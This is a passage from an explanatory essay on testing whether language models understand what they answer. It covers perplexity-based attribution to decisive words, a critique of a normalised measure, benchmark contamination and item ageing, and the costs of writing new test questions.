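A learner can have one of these properties without the others. The first learner in the table is perfectly stable but ignores the difference between rain and a forecast. The second uses that difference but can't transfer the idea to gravel. Another learner might know the right principle but apply it unreliably. A single score for "understanding" would not show which of these problems a learner has.

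### Checking what drives the answer

Block's machine would pass all of these tests, so some researchers study how a model reaches its answer. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's preference depends on the word that should decide it.

Their measure is perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. One of their pairs is "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The test has three steps:

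1. Write one prompt that correctly labels the first sentence grammatical and the second ungrammatical, and another with the sentences swapped, so that the labels are wrong.
2. Check that the model gives the correct prompt the lower overall perplexity.
3. Compare the two prompts token by token, and calculate what share of the total difference falls on the decisive words, "herself" and "himself".

Prins and colleagues calculated this share in two ways. The plain share is the sum of the differences on the decisive words divided by the total. The normalised share is the average per decisive word minus the share of the median token, which shows whether the decisive words matter more than a typical one. They tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

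| Task | Pairs | Highest normalised share |
|---|---|---|
| Find the one real word among made-up words | 250 | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Tell an ambiguous sentence from a clear one | 2,097 | about 1 |
| Match "herself" or "himself" to a name | 1,000 | about 0.5 |
| Reject "respected by some picture" | 1,000 | about 0.5 |
| Tell a stereotype from its opposite | 1,286 | about 0.5 |

The made-up words were used to check the method, since the real word should account for nearly all the difference. Measured by the plain share, the real word accounted for most of the difference. In the other tasks, the decisive words mattered more than other words but didn't explain the whole difference, and models could be accurate without a high plain share. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models also rely on cues other than the expected ones.

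The normalised shares are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. Suppose "herself" and "himself" each account for half the difference and no other token changes. The plain share is then 1, but the average per word is 0.5 and the median is 0, so the normalised share is 0.5. An uneven split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same result. The formula therefore produces a maximum of about one half when two decisive words explain the whole difference. The plain share is better evidence because it has no such ceiling.

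An incomplete plain share can also have a harmless cause. A decisive word affects the tokens after it, and in the stereotype task some of the difference fell on the full stop, perhaps because the model gave a high probability to the sentence continuing. Raw perplexity also exaggerates changes in improbable words. Doubling a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers its perplexity by 500, but doubling it from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers it by only 2. Both changes count equally in the overall perplexity used to determine which prompt the model prefers. Prins and colleagues chose raw values to capture such spikes, but a tester who wants to break down the preference itself should use logarithms.

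The researchers acknowledge that they covered few tasks and models, and that a stereotype may depend on the whole sentence. The models are also small, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

Studies of simpler networks have examined their internal workings in more detail. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers found that, for a while during training, a network could contain both a general method and a table of memorised sums that interfered with its answers to new ones. Its scores improved once further training had removed the memorised sums, so it had the competence before its scores reflected it. They could find the method because the network was small and did only one thing, unlike a large language model.

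### How items age

Once a type of question is public, developers can train models on it, and a pass becomes weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose 95% of models with the tested understanding pass a new type of item, and 5% of those without it. If training on similar items raises the pass rate of models without the understanding to 60%, a pass multiplies the odds of understanding by 1.6 instead of 19. Starting from even odds, the probability of understanding after a pass falls from 0.95 to 0.61. Something like this happened with the Winograd schemas, which systems learned to answer after training on many similar pronoun questions.

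*Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), sent to an early AI mailing list, quotes a comparison from Dennett's essay that fits this problem. A city counts as great if, on a random day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. Few ordinary towns would pass, but a town could hire some musicians, athletes and a chef, and rent a Rembrandt, just to pass the test.

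Training on a type of question may teach the understanding behind it or only how to answer that type, and a higher score doesn't show which. The small model trained on "none of the above" items, for example, had partly just learned to choose that option more often. To tell the difference, the examiner needs to ask a different type of question about the same idea.

Keeping questions private prevents a model from memorising them, but doesn't stop developers from training on the same type of question. If the model runs on its developer's computers, every test also sends the developer the questions. Privacy also makes the results harder to trust. Shieber notes that a conversation convinces only the judge who knows that the questions were random and secret, since anyone else might be looking at a rehearsed demonstration. Outsiders also can't check a private answer key for mistakes. A tester can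 publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before the test and release the questions when they are retired, which proves that nobody changed them in between.

New questions avoid some of these problems but take more work to produce. At Ernest Davis's rate of three Winograd schemas an hour, writing 100 replacements would take over 30 hours, not counting the time to check them. A language model drafts faster, but if checkers reject 19% of its questions, as they did for the new English terms, 100 usable questions require about 124 drafts. A program can fill in templates with almost no work, but the resulting questions are all of one type.

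New items may also be easier or harder than old ones. To allow for this, the tester can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the old items appeared. Suppose it scores 60% on the old items and 58% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 95% and 75%. The new items seem to be about 2 points harder, so ageing would explain the other 18 points of the recent model's 20-point drop. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one of them is close to a perfect score.
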